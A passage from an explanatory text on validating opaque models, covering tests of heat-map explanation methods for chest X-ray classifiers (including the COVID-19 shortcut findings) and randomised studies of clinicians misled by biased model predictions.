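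The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter about purchased models. A bank there may not treat one as fit for purpose unless it fully understands the model. The bank in the example could also use an option mentioned in international guidance that insurance supervisors issued in July 2025, and let the complex model challenge and fine-tune a traditional one without making the decisions itself. If the two models disagreed about applicants with high card use, for instance, a person could find out why before anyone received a loan.

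### The case for testing outcomes instead

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London questions whether users need explanations and argues that it is more important to show that a system is accurate and reliable for a particular use. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that they still do not fully understand how lithium works, but they had good evidence that both drugs helped patients. Medicine has also produced many convincing explanations for treatments that turned out not to work.

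In *Beyond Explainability* (2025), Dalit Ken-Dror Feldman and Daniel Benoliel apply a similar argument to regulation. They call for validation, meaning checks that outputs are reliable, consistent and robust, to become a central part of AI regulation. They consider this more practical than explanation and often cheaper. They also warn that explanations can increase people's trust in a recommendation even when it is wrong. They classify explainable systems that have not been validated as unsuitable for high-stakes use, and valid but opaque ones as potentially acceptable with proper safeguards.

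Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel think developers should still provide explanations where the burden is reasonable and the benefit significant, and that validation should not become an excuse for secrecy. They differ from the banking agencies partly in vocabulary, since validation under SR 26-2 covers a model's design as well as its results. They also cite the Federal Reserve's earlier guidance as an example of mandatory testing, but the guidance that replaced it imposes no requirements.

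The drug comparison fits a bank's usual tests poorly. The best evidence for a medicine comes from randomized trials, whereas a bank tests its model on people it chose to lend to, using data its own staff extracted. Even the model with the leaked telephone calls had excellent results in such tests.

A bank could run something closer to a trial by approving a random sample of the applicants its model would refuse. If it lent to 1,000 of them, 12 per cent defaulted and each default cost 5,000 dollars, the experiment would cost 600,000 dollars before interest income. To learn whether the strange part of that curve was right, the bank would have to lend in the same way to people with high card use. This may be good value for a large lender. A capital model is much harder to test by its outcomes, because the bank needs an average default rate over good and bad years, and ten years of records may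 contain only one recession. Even a perfect trial would not provide the reasons for refusal that American law requires the bank to give applicants.

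## Heat maps on chest X-rays: testing an explanation method

In 2020 several research groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such detectors and found that most of their performance came from features unrelated to the disease. One was the small marker that hospitals put on an X-ray to show the patient's left or right side. Heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the model's output, helped them find it. Such maps can misrepresent the model, so a validator has to test the method that produces them before accepting them as evidence.

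### Shortcuts in the COVID-19 detectors

The fault came from the training data, as it did with the telephone calls in the bank's loan model. DeGrave and colleagues took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another, as had the groups whose work they were checking. The COVID-19 images came from an online collection of 408 X-rays, mostly figures from scientific papers, and the others from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis, and researchers call such a difference a shortcut.

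The first sign of trouble was that the model lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers tested other explanations for the drop, but simpler models did no better, and the drop remained when the researchers counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The test at other hospitals showed that the model had learned something that did not transfer, but did not show what that was.

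The heat maps highlighted features the model might be using, sometimes the lungs, but often also the side markers, arrows drawn on the image, the image edges and the diaphragm. The researchers then trained a second kind of network to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and vice versa. It changed the opacity of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also frequently added or removed markers and altered the borders.

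Finally, the researchers edited the X-rays. They swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative image. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one, which divides them by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps lowered the positive image's score as much, and only four raised the negative image's score more. In another X-ray, they moved the patient's shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tend to be in the COVID-19 images, and the log odds rose by 6.57.

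These edits are interventional evidence, and they would show that the model relied on the markers even if the heat maps were worthless. The maps helped the researchers decide what to edit.

Testing at other hospitals can also miss a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals. If infected patients differ from others in these respects at every hospital, a detector can use the difference and remain accurate. A later study, *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, describes heat maps that consistently highlighted relevant parts of the lungs but also monitor wires, tubes and annotations, which it calls possible shortcuts. To find out whether a model uses them, somebody would have to remove them from the images and run the model again.

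### How to compute a heat map

An image classifier turns the pixel values x into a score S(x) for a diagnosis. The simplest heat map is the gradient, ∂S/∂xᵢ, which measures how fast the score changes as pixel i gets brighter. Software can calculate it for every pixel in a single backward pass through the network.

The gradient can miss important pixels. Suppose that a model looks for two markers, either of which is enough for the full score:

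S = min(x₁ + x₂, 1)

Each x is 1 if its marker is present and 0 if it is absent. In an X-ray with both markers, the sum is 2, so making one marker slightly fainter does not change the output, and both gradients are zero.

Integrated gradients deal with this problem by starting from a baseline image x̄, such as a black one, and adding up the gradients while the baseline gradually turns into the X-ray:

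IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

In the example, the score rises until α reaches 0.5 and then stays level, so each marker receives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. DeGrave and colleagues used a variant that averages over many baselines taken from the COVID-negative training images. Their maps therefore explain how an X-ray's score differs from that of typical negative images. The impossibility theorems from the discussion of loan refusals apply to integrated gradients, so such a map cannot guarantee how the score will change if someone edits the image.

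Grad-CAM, another widely used method, works on the network's last convolutional layer. This layer consists of small grids A¹, …, Aᴷ, each of which records where in the image a certain pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the score over each grid to obtain a weight αₖ, and then computes

map = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

DeGrave and colleagues used DenseNet-121, in which these grids have 7 × 7 cells for an image of 224 × 224 pixels. Each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels, so the map is too coarse to separate a marker from the shoulder beside it.

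Occlusion does not need gradients. The analyst covers part of the image with a grey square, records how far the score falls, and moves the square to the next position, as described in the review *Weak Localization of Radiographic Manifestations in Pulmonary Tuberculosis from Chest X-ray*. With squares of 14 × 14 pixels, a 224 × 224 image takes 256 runs of the model, and smaller squares take more. Each run tests an actual change to the input, but occlusion assigns zero importance to both markers in the example, because covering one leaves the other in view. The analyst would have to cover both at once to detect their effect.

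### Randomising the model

If a heat map describes what a model has learned, it should change when the model's learned weights are replaced with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on several networks for photographs and other simple images. They randomized the weights layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the new maps with the originals.

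The heat maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Those from guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed, and the same was true when it was combined with Grad-CAM. Anyone using either of these last two methods to look for a fault in a model would have seen much the same picture with or without the fault.

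Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible in the map after the researchers had randomised many layers, because the method multiplies the gradient by the pixel values and so reproduces the shapes in the image. But the correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero when the comparison included whether each pixel counted for or against the class. A person looking at the maps could easily miss this change. An edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without access to the model, also produced pictures much like some of the heat maps.

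In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet a viewer might still have mistaken their integrated-gradients maps for those of a network trained on the correct labels.

A method that passes both tests depends on the model and on the relationship it learned. It may still highlight the wrong part of the image, since a method that picked a different random region for every model would also pass. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that a method that fails can pass with different images or a different task. In its modified test, each image contained several objects and different models had to recognise different ones, and guided backpropagation passed. A validator should therefore run the tests on the X-ray model being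 assessed instead of relying on a published list of good methods.

### Planting a cue

Nobody knows the correct heat map for an ordinary X-ray, but researchers can build a test model for which they know much of what the heat map should show. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) give the example of a cancer centre that stamps its images with a watermark in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*. Adding a watermark to the positive images is not enough for a test, because the model might still use the medical signs and ignore the watermark.

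They therefore weaken the medical signs first. Each image keeps its label with probability r and otherwise receives the opposite one. Without the watermark, a model's expected accuracy is then at most

p* = max(r, 1 − r)

which is 50 per cent for r = 0.5. The researchers next add the watermark to every image whose new label is positive. A model that reaches 95 per cent accuracy on a large test set must be using it.

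Zhou and colleagues trained 100 such models on photographs of similar bird species, with cues that included watermarks, blurring and changes of brightness. Seventy of the models were more than 95 per cent accurate. For these, nearly all of the heat map should have fallen in the area that the cue could alter, but none of the five methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69 per cent of its map in areas that made up 40 per cent of the image, compared with the 40 per cent expected from a random map.

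Researchers can also check directly that a model relies on a planted cue. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) planted patches of noise in one class of a set of pneumonia X-rays, then moved them to the other class. The model's accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 0.

In practice, validators usually don't know beforehand what a shortcut will look like. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined this situation with X-rays of hands and knees in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In one experiment they put a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty. They counted a model as faulty if adding a cue such as this tag moved more than 85 per cent of other images into the tagged class, and as normal if every cue they tried moved fewer than 10 per cent.

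The heat maps could reveal a faulty model when the researchers knew about a visible cue and looked at images containing it. The maps were less effective when the cue was a blurred background. They also produced false alarms by highlighting a cue in models that did not use it. On images without the cue, the maps of faulty and normal models were too similar to tell apart. In an accompanying experiment with 200 people, no explanation method helped participants who had not been told what to look for.

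Passing a planted-cue test shows that a method can find that kind of cue in that kind of model, but gives little assurance that it can find other kinds. For example, a method that finds a hospital tag may miss a difference in contrast between two scanners, which affects every pixel slightly.

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) used real findings instead of artificial cues in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*. They studied vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image, and began with X-rays on which experts had marked a finding with a box. They kept a case only if the model answered correctly, its answer flipped when an image editor removed the finding from the box, and its answer stayed the same when the editor altered everything outside the box. This left 3,940 cases across six models.

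None of the 11 existing methods reliably found the area the expert had marked. The table gives the overlap for models that answered without first writing out their reasoning. Overlap is the area shared by the method's region and the expert's box, as a percentage of the area covered by either or both. ImaGenome, VinDr-CXR and PadChest-GR are the three collections of X-rays.

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
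|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 11.7 | 9.4 | 13.1 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

Gradient-weighted attention has the best score of the existing methods on ImaGenome, but apparently only because it marked nearly the whole image. Its regions included 99.9 per cent of the experts' boxes in that collection and 100 per cent in the other two, but most of what it marked lay outside the boxes.

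MedFocus covers one anatomical region at a time, such as the left lung, and reports the region whose removal most reduces the probability of the model's answer. It has a substantial lead on two of the collections, but Xiong and colleagues designed both the method and the benchmark, and both depend on altering whole regions. Low overlap is also not always an error, because a model may use only a small part of the box, and a faithful map would then mark only that part.

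### Deleting the highlighted pixels

A deletion test works on the model that a hospital wants to use, whereas planted cues require a specially trained one. The analyst removes patches of the X-ray in order, starting with the most highlighted, and plots the model's confidence as it falls. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall faster than when the analyst removes patches in random order. In an insertion test, the analyst starts with an empty image and restores the most highlighted patches first.

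Something has to replace the removed patches. A black square on a scan is unusual, and the model may respond to the square instead of to the missing tissue. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much the choice of replacement matters for a network that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or lesion-free. They compared three fills with removing the patch from the network's computation. The table gives the area under the confidence curve for random deletion and the two best methods; lower values are better.

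| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient attention rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Patch removed from the computation | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

A validator who used only black squares would have concluded that both methods were about as good as chance, although both were clearly better than chance with the patches properly removed. Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of methods changes with the protocol, but the differences between the two leaders are well within the margins of error, so the data do not show that either is better. The study also used a single model, which classified only 57 per cent of 116 test scans correctly.

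Another way to deal with unnatural squares is to retrain the model. Poolpol and colleagues describe a benchmark by Hooker and others that removes the most highlighted pixels from the images and trains a new model on what remains. The new model has been trained on images with blank patches, so a fall in accuracy should reflect the lost information. Several heat-map methods performed little better than random rankings of the pixels in this test. Researchers later proposed filling the gaps with realistic values, which avoids retraining.

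Both versions of the test can reject a correct map. In the example with two markers, deleting the first leaves the score at 1 and deleting the second takes it to 0, so whichever marker is deleted first appears useless. Zhou and colleagues raise this objection, and a different one to retraining. Suppose that a model uses only the left marker, although the right one carries the same information. If the analyst deletes the left marker from every image and retrains the model, the retrained model can use the right marker and be just as accurate, so the left marker would appear never to have mattered. Retraining measures what information the data contain, but a validator usually needs to know what the existing model uses.

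If a heat map passes the deletion test without the model being retrained, the patches it highlights affect this model's output more than random patches do. The test cannot show what in those patches matters. If a breathing tube crosses the diseased part of a lung, for example, deleting that area removes both the tube and the signs of disease.

*Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) compared heat maps with the effect of covering each patch of the image on the model's answer. The maps showed attention, the weight that a vision-language model gives to each part of the image while it produces its answer. For the basic version of MedGemma-4B, a medical model, the correlation between a patch's attention and the effect of covering it was −0.098, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On a second set of X-rays it was +0.061. Both figures are so close to zero that the maps were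 practically useless as a guide to what affected the answer.

Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a correlation of +0.137. But it gave the same answer without the image in 99.1 per cent of cases, so covering patches of the image had almost no effect that a heat map could match. A validator should therefore check that a model uses the image at all before judging its heat map.

As controls, Sadanandan and Behzadan tested two conventional X-ray classifiers with parts of the same protocol and report that the classifiers' Grad-CAM maps passed. The margin was small. In the insertion test, one classifier scored 0.690 with patches ordered by its map and 0.666 with patches in random order.

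### New seeds and slightly altered images

Training the same network twice from different random starting points usually produces two models of similar accuracy, but their heat maps can differ a great deal. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) compares such pairs on X-rays of collapsed lungs, using a measure of visual similarity on which 1 means identical. The most repeatable method, XRAI, scored 0.643 and the least repeatable, SmoothGrad, 0.176. The outlines from a U-Net, a type of network trained directly to outline abnormalities, scored 0.976. A study of eye photographs, *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, compares models of the same design trained on different parts of the data. For two of the four designs, the median correlations between maps were generally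 between 0 and 0.25.

Heat maps from two training runs may differ because the models use different features, in which case both maps may be right, or because the heat-map method is unreliable. Some change is expected, since a map must change with the model's weights to pass the randomisation test. To find the cause, a validator can make the same edit to the X-rays given to both models, such as exchanging the side markers. If the edit has the same effect on both models but only one map highlights the marker, the heat-map method is at fault. If only one model responds to the edit, the maps may be correct, and the bigger concern is that the next retraining could introduce a shortcut.

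Making small changes to the image is a cleaner test because the model stays the same. Poolpol and colleagues cite work in which imperceptible changes altered the heat map. Those changes were designed to alter it, and ordinary noise may do less harm. Here too, the validator should record whether the model's score changed, since a map that changes with the score may be faithful.

Passing a repeatability test shows that a map is not an accident of one training run or one image file. It is only weak evidence that the map is right, because an edge detector, which ignores the model, would produce the same map after every training run.

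### Comparing maps with radiologists' markings

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists on ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists outlined each finding as a reference. A separate group of radiologists then outlined the same findings to show how well radiologists agree with one another. The researchers trained 30 networks for each combination of method and network design and pooled their outputs.

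Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its overlap with the reference, averaged over the ten findings, was 26.6 per cent worse than that of the second group of radiologists (95 per cent confidence interval 18.1 to 35.0). The researchers also checked whether the hottest point of the map fell inside the outline, and here Grad-CAM was 29.4 per cent worse (15.0 to 43.2). It did worst on lung lesions, but on consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces, its overlap was better than the radiologists'.

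The result for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, shows how hard such scores are to interpret. The networks detected these devices almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.969, but the heat map's hottest point fell on the device in only 35.7 per cent of cases. The networks may have relied on the device and Grad-CAM failed to highlight it, or they may have relied on something else in the image, which the map correctly highlighted. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to know whether poor results come from the method or the model.

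Agreement with a radiologist measures plausibility, which is how reasonable an explanation seems to an expert, but not faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model used. If a COVID-19 detector relies on the side marker, a radiologist will agree with a map that highlights the lungs, and the hospital will be misled. A map that highlights the marker would reveal the fault, even though the radiologist would disagree with it. The comparison is useful when other tests have already shown that the map is faithful, because disagreement then indicates that the model relies on something a radiologist would not use.

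Developers still cite plausibility as support for their maps. In *PulmoX-Net*, which presents a classifier for lung conditions, clinicians gave 100 Grad-CAM maps an average rating of 4.39 out of 5. All 100 came from correct classifications, so the review did not cover errors, where a hospital most needs to know what went wrong. The clinicians also noted that nine of the maps visibly highlighted artefacts. A validator would do best to start by editing those nine images.

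Overlap scores also need a control, because lungs and hearts are in roughly the same place in every chest X-ray. Sadanandan and Behzadan moved the radiologists' boxes to other positions and scored the maps again. MedGemma's attention maps scored 0.037 on the true boxes, 0.042 on shifted boxes and 0.052 on boxes placed at random far away. Without the moved boxes, a reader might have mistaken 0.037 for weak agreement.

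Some developers now report several tests together. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* compares the share of the heat map inside the lesion with the lesion's share of the image, and adds deletion, insertion and weight randomisation tests for all 47 test patients. It states that these measures describe the internal consistency of the model and its explanations, and are not evidence that the maps identify clinically meaningful structures.

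### A protocol for validators

Researchers have shown that the party being audited can manipulate explanation methods, so the validator should run them independently, on images of the validator's choosing and on the exact model that the hospital will use. Before accepting a heat map as evidence, the validator could take these steps:

1. **Write down the claim.** Choose one that an experiment could refute, such as "Replacing the side marker will not change the diagnosis". Fix the heat-map settings, the test images and the pass marks before seeing any results.
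2. **Check that the model uses the image.** Run it with blank images and with images from other patients. If the answers stay the same, stop here.
3. **Randomise the weights.** Compare the maps numerically, including the signs, and compare them with the output of an edge detector. Reject the method if its maps hardly change.
4. **Plant cues in test models.** Use at least one visible cue and one that affects the whole image, and confirm by adding and removing each cue that the model relies on it. Include a model that ignores the cue, to count false alarms.
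5. **Delete the highlighted patches in the real model.** Compare the drop with that from random patches of the same size, using at least two kinds of fill. Delete patches together as well as singly, in case one can stand in for another.
6. **Repeat with small changes and new seeds.** Record the model's scores along with the maps, to separate an unstable method from an unstable model.
7. **Test the claim itself by editing X-rays.** Exchange the marker, move the shoulders or remove the tube, and compare the effect with that of random edits. If the claim fails, discard the map, however well the method did in the earlier steps.
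8. **Ask radiologists last.** Record their agreement as plausibility, separately from the other results, and follow up the maps they find strange with further edits.

The validator should test the model at other hospitals whatever the outcome, and repeat steps 2, 3, 5 and 7 whenever the developer releases a new version.

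## Clinicians given explanations of a biased model

A heat map can pass all of these tests and still not help the doctor who sees it. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan studied this problem in a randomised study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023). They deliberately biased some of their models and showed clinicians the predictions, in half of the cases with heat maps that revealed the bias. The clinicians still followed the biased models, and the heat maps made no clear difference.

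### A visible bias that clinicians missed

The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, each read nine short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was the cause in each case. The first two cases came without a model's predictions and served as the baseline. Physician's Weekly (2023) reports that the next six included predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. The last came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

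The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the predictions and 226 to see a heat map of the X-ray as well. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density. A caption in the University of Michigan's version of the article describes a patient without pneumonia whom some clinicians diagnosed with it, even though the heat map clearly marked areas outside the lungs.

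The table adds each reported change to the baseline accuracy of 73.0 per cent.

| Predictions from | Heat map | Change in percentage points | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | No | +2.9 | 75.9% |
| Standard model | Yes | +4.4 | 77.4% |
| Biased model | No | −11.3 | 61.7% |
| Biased model | Yes | −9.1 | 63.9% |

With the biased models, the clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who did not (the table's figures are rounded). The difference was not statistically significant, and even if it is real, the heat maps undid only about a fifth of the harm. Most of the loss without heat maps came from clinicians adopting the models' false alarms, which lowered their specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom they correctly judge not to have it.

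A hospital can use these figures for a rough estimate. Suppose that its model behaves like the standard one for most patients and like the biased one for a share b of them. With heat maps, the gain and the loss cancel out when

4.4 × (1 − b) = 9.1 × b

which gives b ≈ 0.33. Above that share, the clinicians would do better without the model.

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the explanations obvious and expected participants to notice that something was wrong. The participants may have lacked the knowledge to do so. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67 per cent did not know that models could be systematically biased, and that the researchers thought training or explanations in words might work better. A heat map shows where the model found its evidence, but the clinician has to work out that highlighted ribs mean the model is reacting to age. The study was an online survey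 with younger participants than average, so it may not predict exactly what happens on a ward.

### Explanations that make an answer easy to check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the user verify the system's answer. In their example, a system claims that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, the user must either solve the maze herself or trust the claim. If the system draws the path, she can quickly check whether it crosses a wall. NP-complete problems have the same property, since finding a solution may take exponentially long while checking a proposed one is fast.

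A heat map for pneumonia offers no such check. The model's score may be wrong even if the map highlights the lungs. Highlighted ribs give the clinician good reason to ignore the score, but it may still be right by luck, and she still has to make the diagnosis herself. On the biased cases, clinicians who interpreted every heat map perfectly would therefore only have returned to roughly the 73 per cent they achieved alone.

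Whether a user can check an answer depends on the task as well as the form of the explanation. If a system gives Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence. If it classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader may miss that the reviewer later calls the film terrible.

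Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 comparisons from published experiments. They ask whether the person and the system together did better than either alone, a result they call complementary performance.

| Did the explanation let people check the answer? | Comparisons | Complementary performance |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | All 5 |
| No | 24 | 3, but people also achieved it with only the system's answers and confidence scores |

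The five successes were maze solving, trivia questions, factual questions about Wikipedia, and two multiple-choice tasks in which people could question a language model. According to Fok and Weld, the explanations in these studies led people to rely on the system appropriately, while explanations in other studies often led people to trust a system even when it was wrong. The 21 failures included sepsis treatment with feature attributions, loan decisions, and predictions of reoffending.

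The match between theory and results is less impressive than it looks, because Fok and Weld themselves classified the explanations as checkable or not after the experiments had been published. None of the five successes involved treating patients. But the theory makes predictions that an experiment could refute. For example, if someone has to say which of three exits from a maze is nearest, Fok and Weld expect that a drawing of the path to the recommended exit will not help, but that a drawing of the shortest paths to all three will.

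They also conclude that, for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the user can check the answer. A program might find a dangerous combination of drugs by an opaque calculation and then cite the warning on the drug's label. The citation does not describe the calculation, but the doctor can read the label. This would not be enough for CK in Vienna or a refused borrower, who have a right to the reasons actually used, or for a validator, who needs to know how the model will treat the next thousand patients. Fok and Weld limit their claim to people deciding individual cases, and think explanations may be better suited to debugging and audits. DeGrave and colleagues used heat maps this way when they found that the COVID-19 detectors relied on side markers.

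### Explanations that persuade or take too long

Fok and Weld cite several experiments in which people trusted a system's advice more simply because it came with an explanation, in one case regardless of the explanation's quality. Users who already agree with the advice may take the explanation as confirmation, and those who disagree may find it easier to explain the difference away than to investigate it. An explanation can also anchor users' judgment if they see it before forming their own view.

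*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test of whether clinicians take in the content of an explanation. In ten cases, the researchers kept the model's recommended insulin dose but shuffled the explanation without telling the physicians, so that it credited the wrong features with the wrong contributions. If physicians accept a dose as readily with the shuffled explanation as with the real one, they are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

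Designers can also make users think harder, for example by presenting evidence for and against several diagnoses without recommending one. Fok and Weld note that such methods, known as cognitive forcing, can improve accuracy but take time and effort, and that users may like them less. A ward physician may not have the time. If checking an explanation takes as long as making the diagnosis without the system, she saves no time by checking and will be tempted to accept the advice unchecked.

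### Agreement can rise while accuracy falls

Hospitals often judge an explanation by whether clinicians agree with the model more often or say they trust it. This can mislead. In an invented example, a model gives a yes-or-no diagnosis for 100 patients and is right about 70 of them. Whenever a clinician rejects its advice, she gives the opposite answer.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
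|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted (out of 70) | 56 | 60 |
| Wrong advice accepted (out of 30) | 9 | 18 |
| Agreement with the model | 56 + 9 = 65 | 60 + 18 = 78 |
| Correct diagnoses | 56 + 21 = 77 | 60 + 12 = 72 |

Because of the explanation, the clinician agrees with the model on 78 patients instead of 65, but correct diagnoses fall from 77 to 72. The clinician accepts four more correct recommendations and nine more wrong ones.

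If the model is better, the same explanation can look like a success. Let p be the share of cases in which the model is right. The explanation raises the acceptance of correct advice by 4/70, or 5.7 percentage points, and that of wrong advice by 9/30, or 30 points. It therefore improves accuracy only if

p × 5.7 > (1 − p) × 30

which requires p to be above about 0.84. With a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, the clinician would gain about two points, although she would be just as bad at recognising wrong advice. A trial that includes only an accurate model cannot tell whether the explanation improved her judgment or made her more obedient. The JAMA study avoided this problem by including biased models. It did not find the pattern in the example, since its heat maps did not make the biased models more harmful.

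The main outcome of such a trial should be the accuracy of the clinician and the system together, compared with each of them alone. To find out why accuracy changed, researchers also need to report how often clinicians accepted wrong advice (over-reliance) and how often they rejected correct advice (under-reliance).

Fok and Weld prefer to call a clinician's reliance appropriate if she accepts advice whenever she can expect the system to do better than she would. They see a flaw in judging each decision by whether the advice was right. A clinician who is right 60 per cent of the time acts sensibly when she defers to a system that is right 99.999 per cent of the time, even in the rare case where the system is wrong. Her expectation can depend on the patient, so she might trust a model in general but not for people over 80. Researchers can apply this standard only if they know how accurate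 both she and the system are for each kind of patient. The acceptance rates are easier to measure, and in a trial with planted errors researchers can use them to see directly whether she notices the errors.

Satisfaction, understanding and stated trust do not show whether an explanation would help doctors make fewer mistakes. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, classified only eight of its studies, 15.7 per cent, as having a low risk of bias. One of these surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated Grad-CAM heat maps highly for understandability and trust. Another randomly assigned 118 people who were not medical experts to one of three kinds of explanation and found that counterfactual images did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction.

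### Explanations compared with advice alone

Advice with an explanation also has to produce better decisions than the same advice without one, and many studies don't make this comparison. The same review describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans in three stages. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent unaided, 87.7 per cent with the model's prediction, and 88.5 per cent when they also saw a heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant. Comparing only the first and last figures would credit the heat map with an improvement that came almost entirely from the prediction.

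*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that 121 participants identified far more of the infected patients with a model's help than with a standard clinical rule, raising sensitivity from 0.10 to about 0.6. Sensitivity was practically the same whether participants learned how the model had reached its answer or only how well it performed. One group saw only figures on the model's performance, another saw the contribution of each feature, and a third saw similar examples. Each group's average sensitivity was between 0.60 and 0.62. The paper's title could therefore lead readers to credit the explanations for the improvement by mistake.

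A good design also separates the effect of the system from the effect of advice in general. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, intensive-care doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. Depending on the patient, each doctor received no advice, information from other doctors, a model's recommendation, or a recommendation with an explanation. Comparing the last two conditions isolates the effect of the explanation. The condition with information from other doctors shows how much the same participants change their doses when the advice comes from colleagues.

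*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes a more realistic setting. Physicians examined a mannequin in a simulated intensive-care unit while an experimenter played the nurse, and they received both safe and unsafe recommendations. Eye tracking can show whether a doctor looked at the explanation before prescribing, but not whether she understood it, so the researchers also need to know what she did with the unsafe advice.

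### Hiding a wrong prediction

If clinicians cannot recognise a bad prediction from its explanation, the system could withhold the prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, using the same three diseases as the JAMA study. Each clinician treated three patients without a model and then six with one. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones.

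The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses, so they could hide every wrong prediction, whereas a real system would have to guess which of its predictions are wrong. To make the test more realistic, they also hid a few correct predictions, about 11 per cent of all those hidden. The table covers only the conditions for which the selection method flagged a prediction as potentially harmful, and it gives 95 per cent confidence intervals.

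| | No model | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
| Unnecessary treatment | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |
| Missed treatment | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |

Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 12 points, a highly significant fall even though the intervals overlap. Hiding the predictions returned unnecessary treatment to its normal level, but clinicians still failed to treat 42 per cent of the conditions that needed treatment, significantly more than the 31 per cent they missed without a model. Missed treatment may be the more dangerous error in these patients.

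Jabbour and colleagues suggest that when the model gave no prediction, some clinicians took this as a sign that the disease was absent, even though each had ticked a box beforehand confirming that it was not. Missed treatment increased by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice and by 2 points among those who had, but the two groups also differed in age and profession, and the study was too small for a firm comparison. The trial did not include explanations, but it shows that even a short message about a model's reliability can change decisions in a way its designers did not intend, so a hospital should test the wording of any warning on the people who will read it.

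### The FDA's condition of independent review

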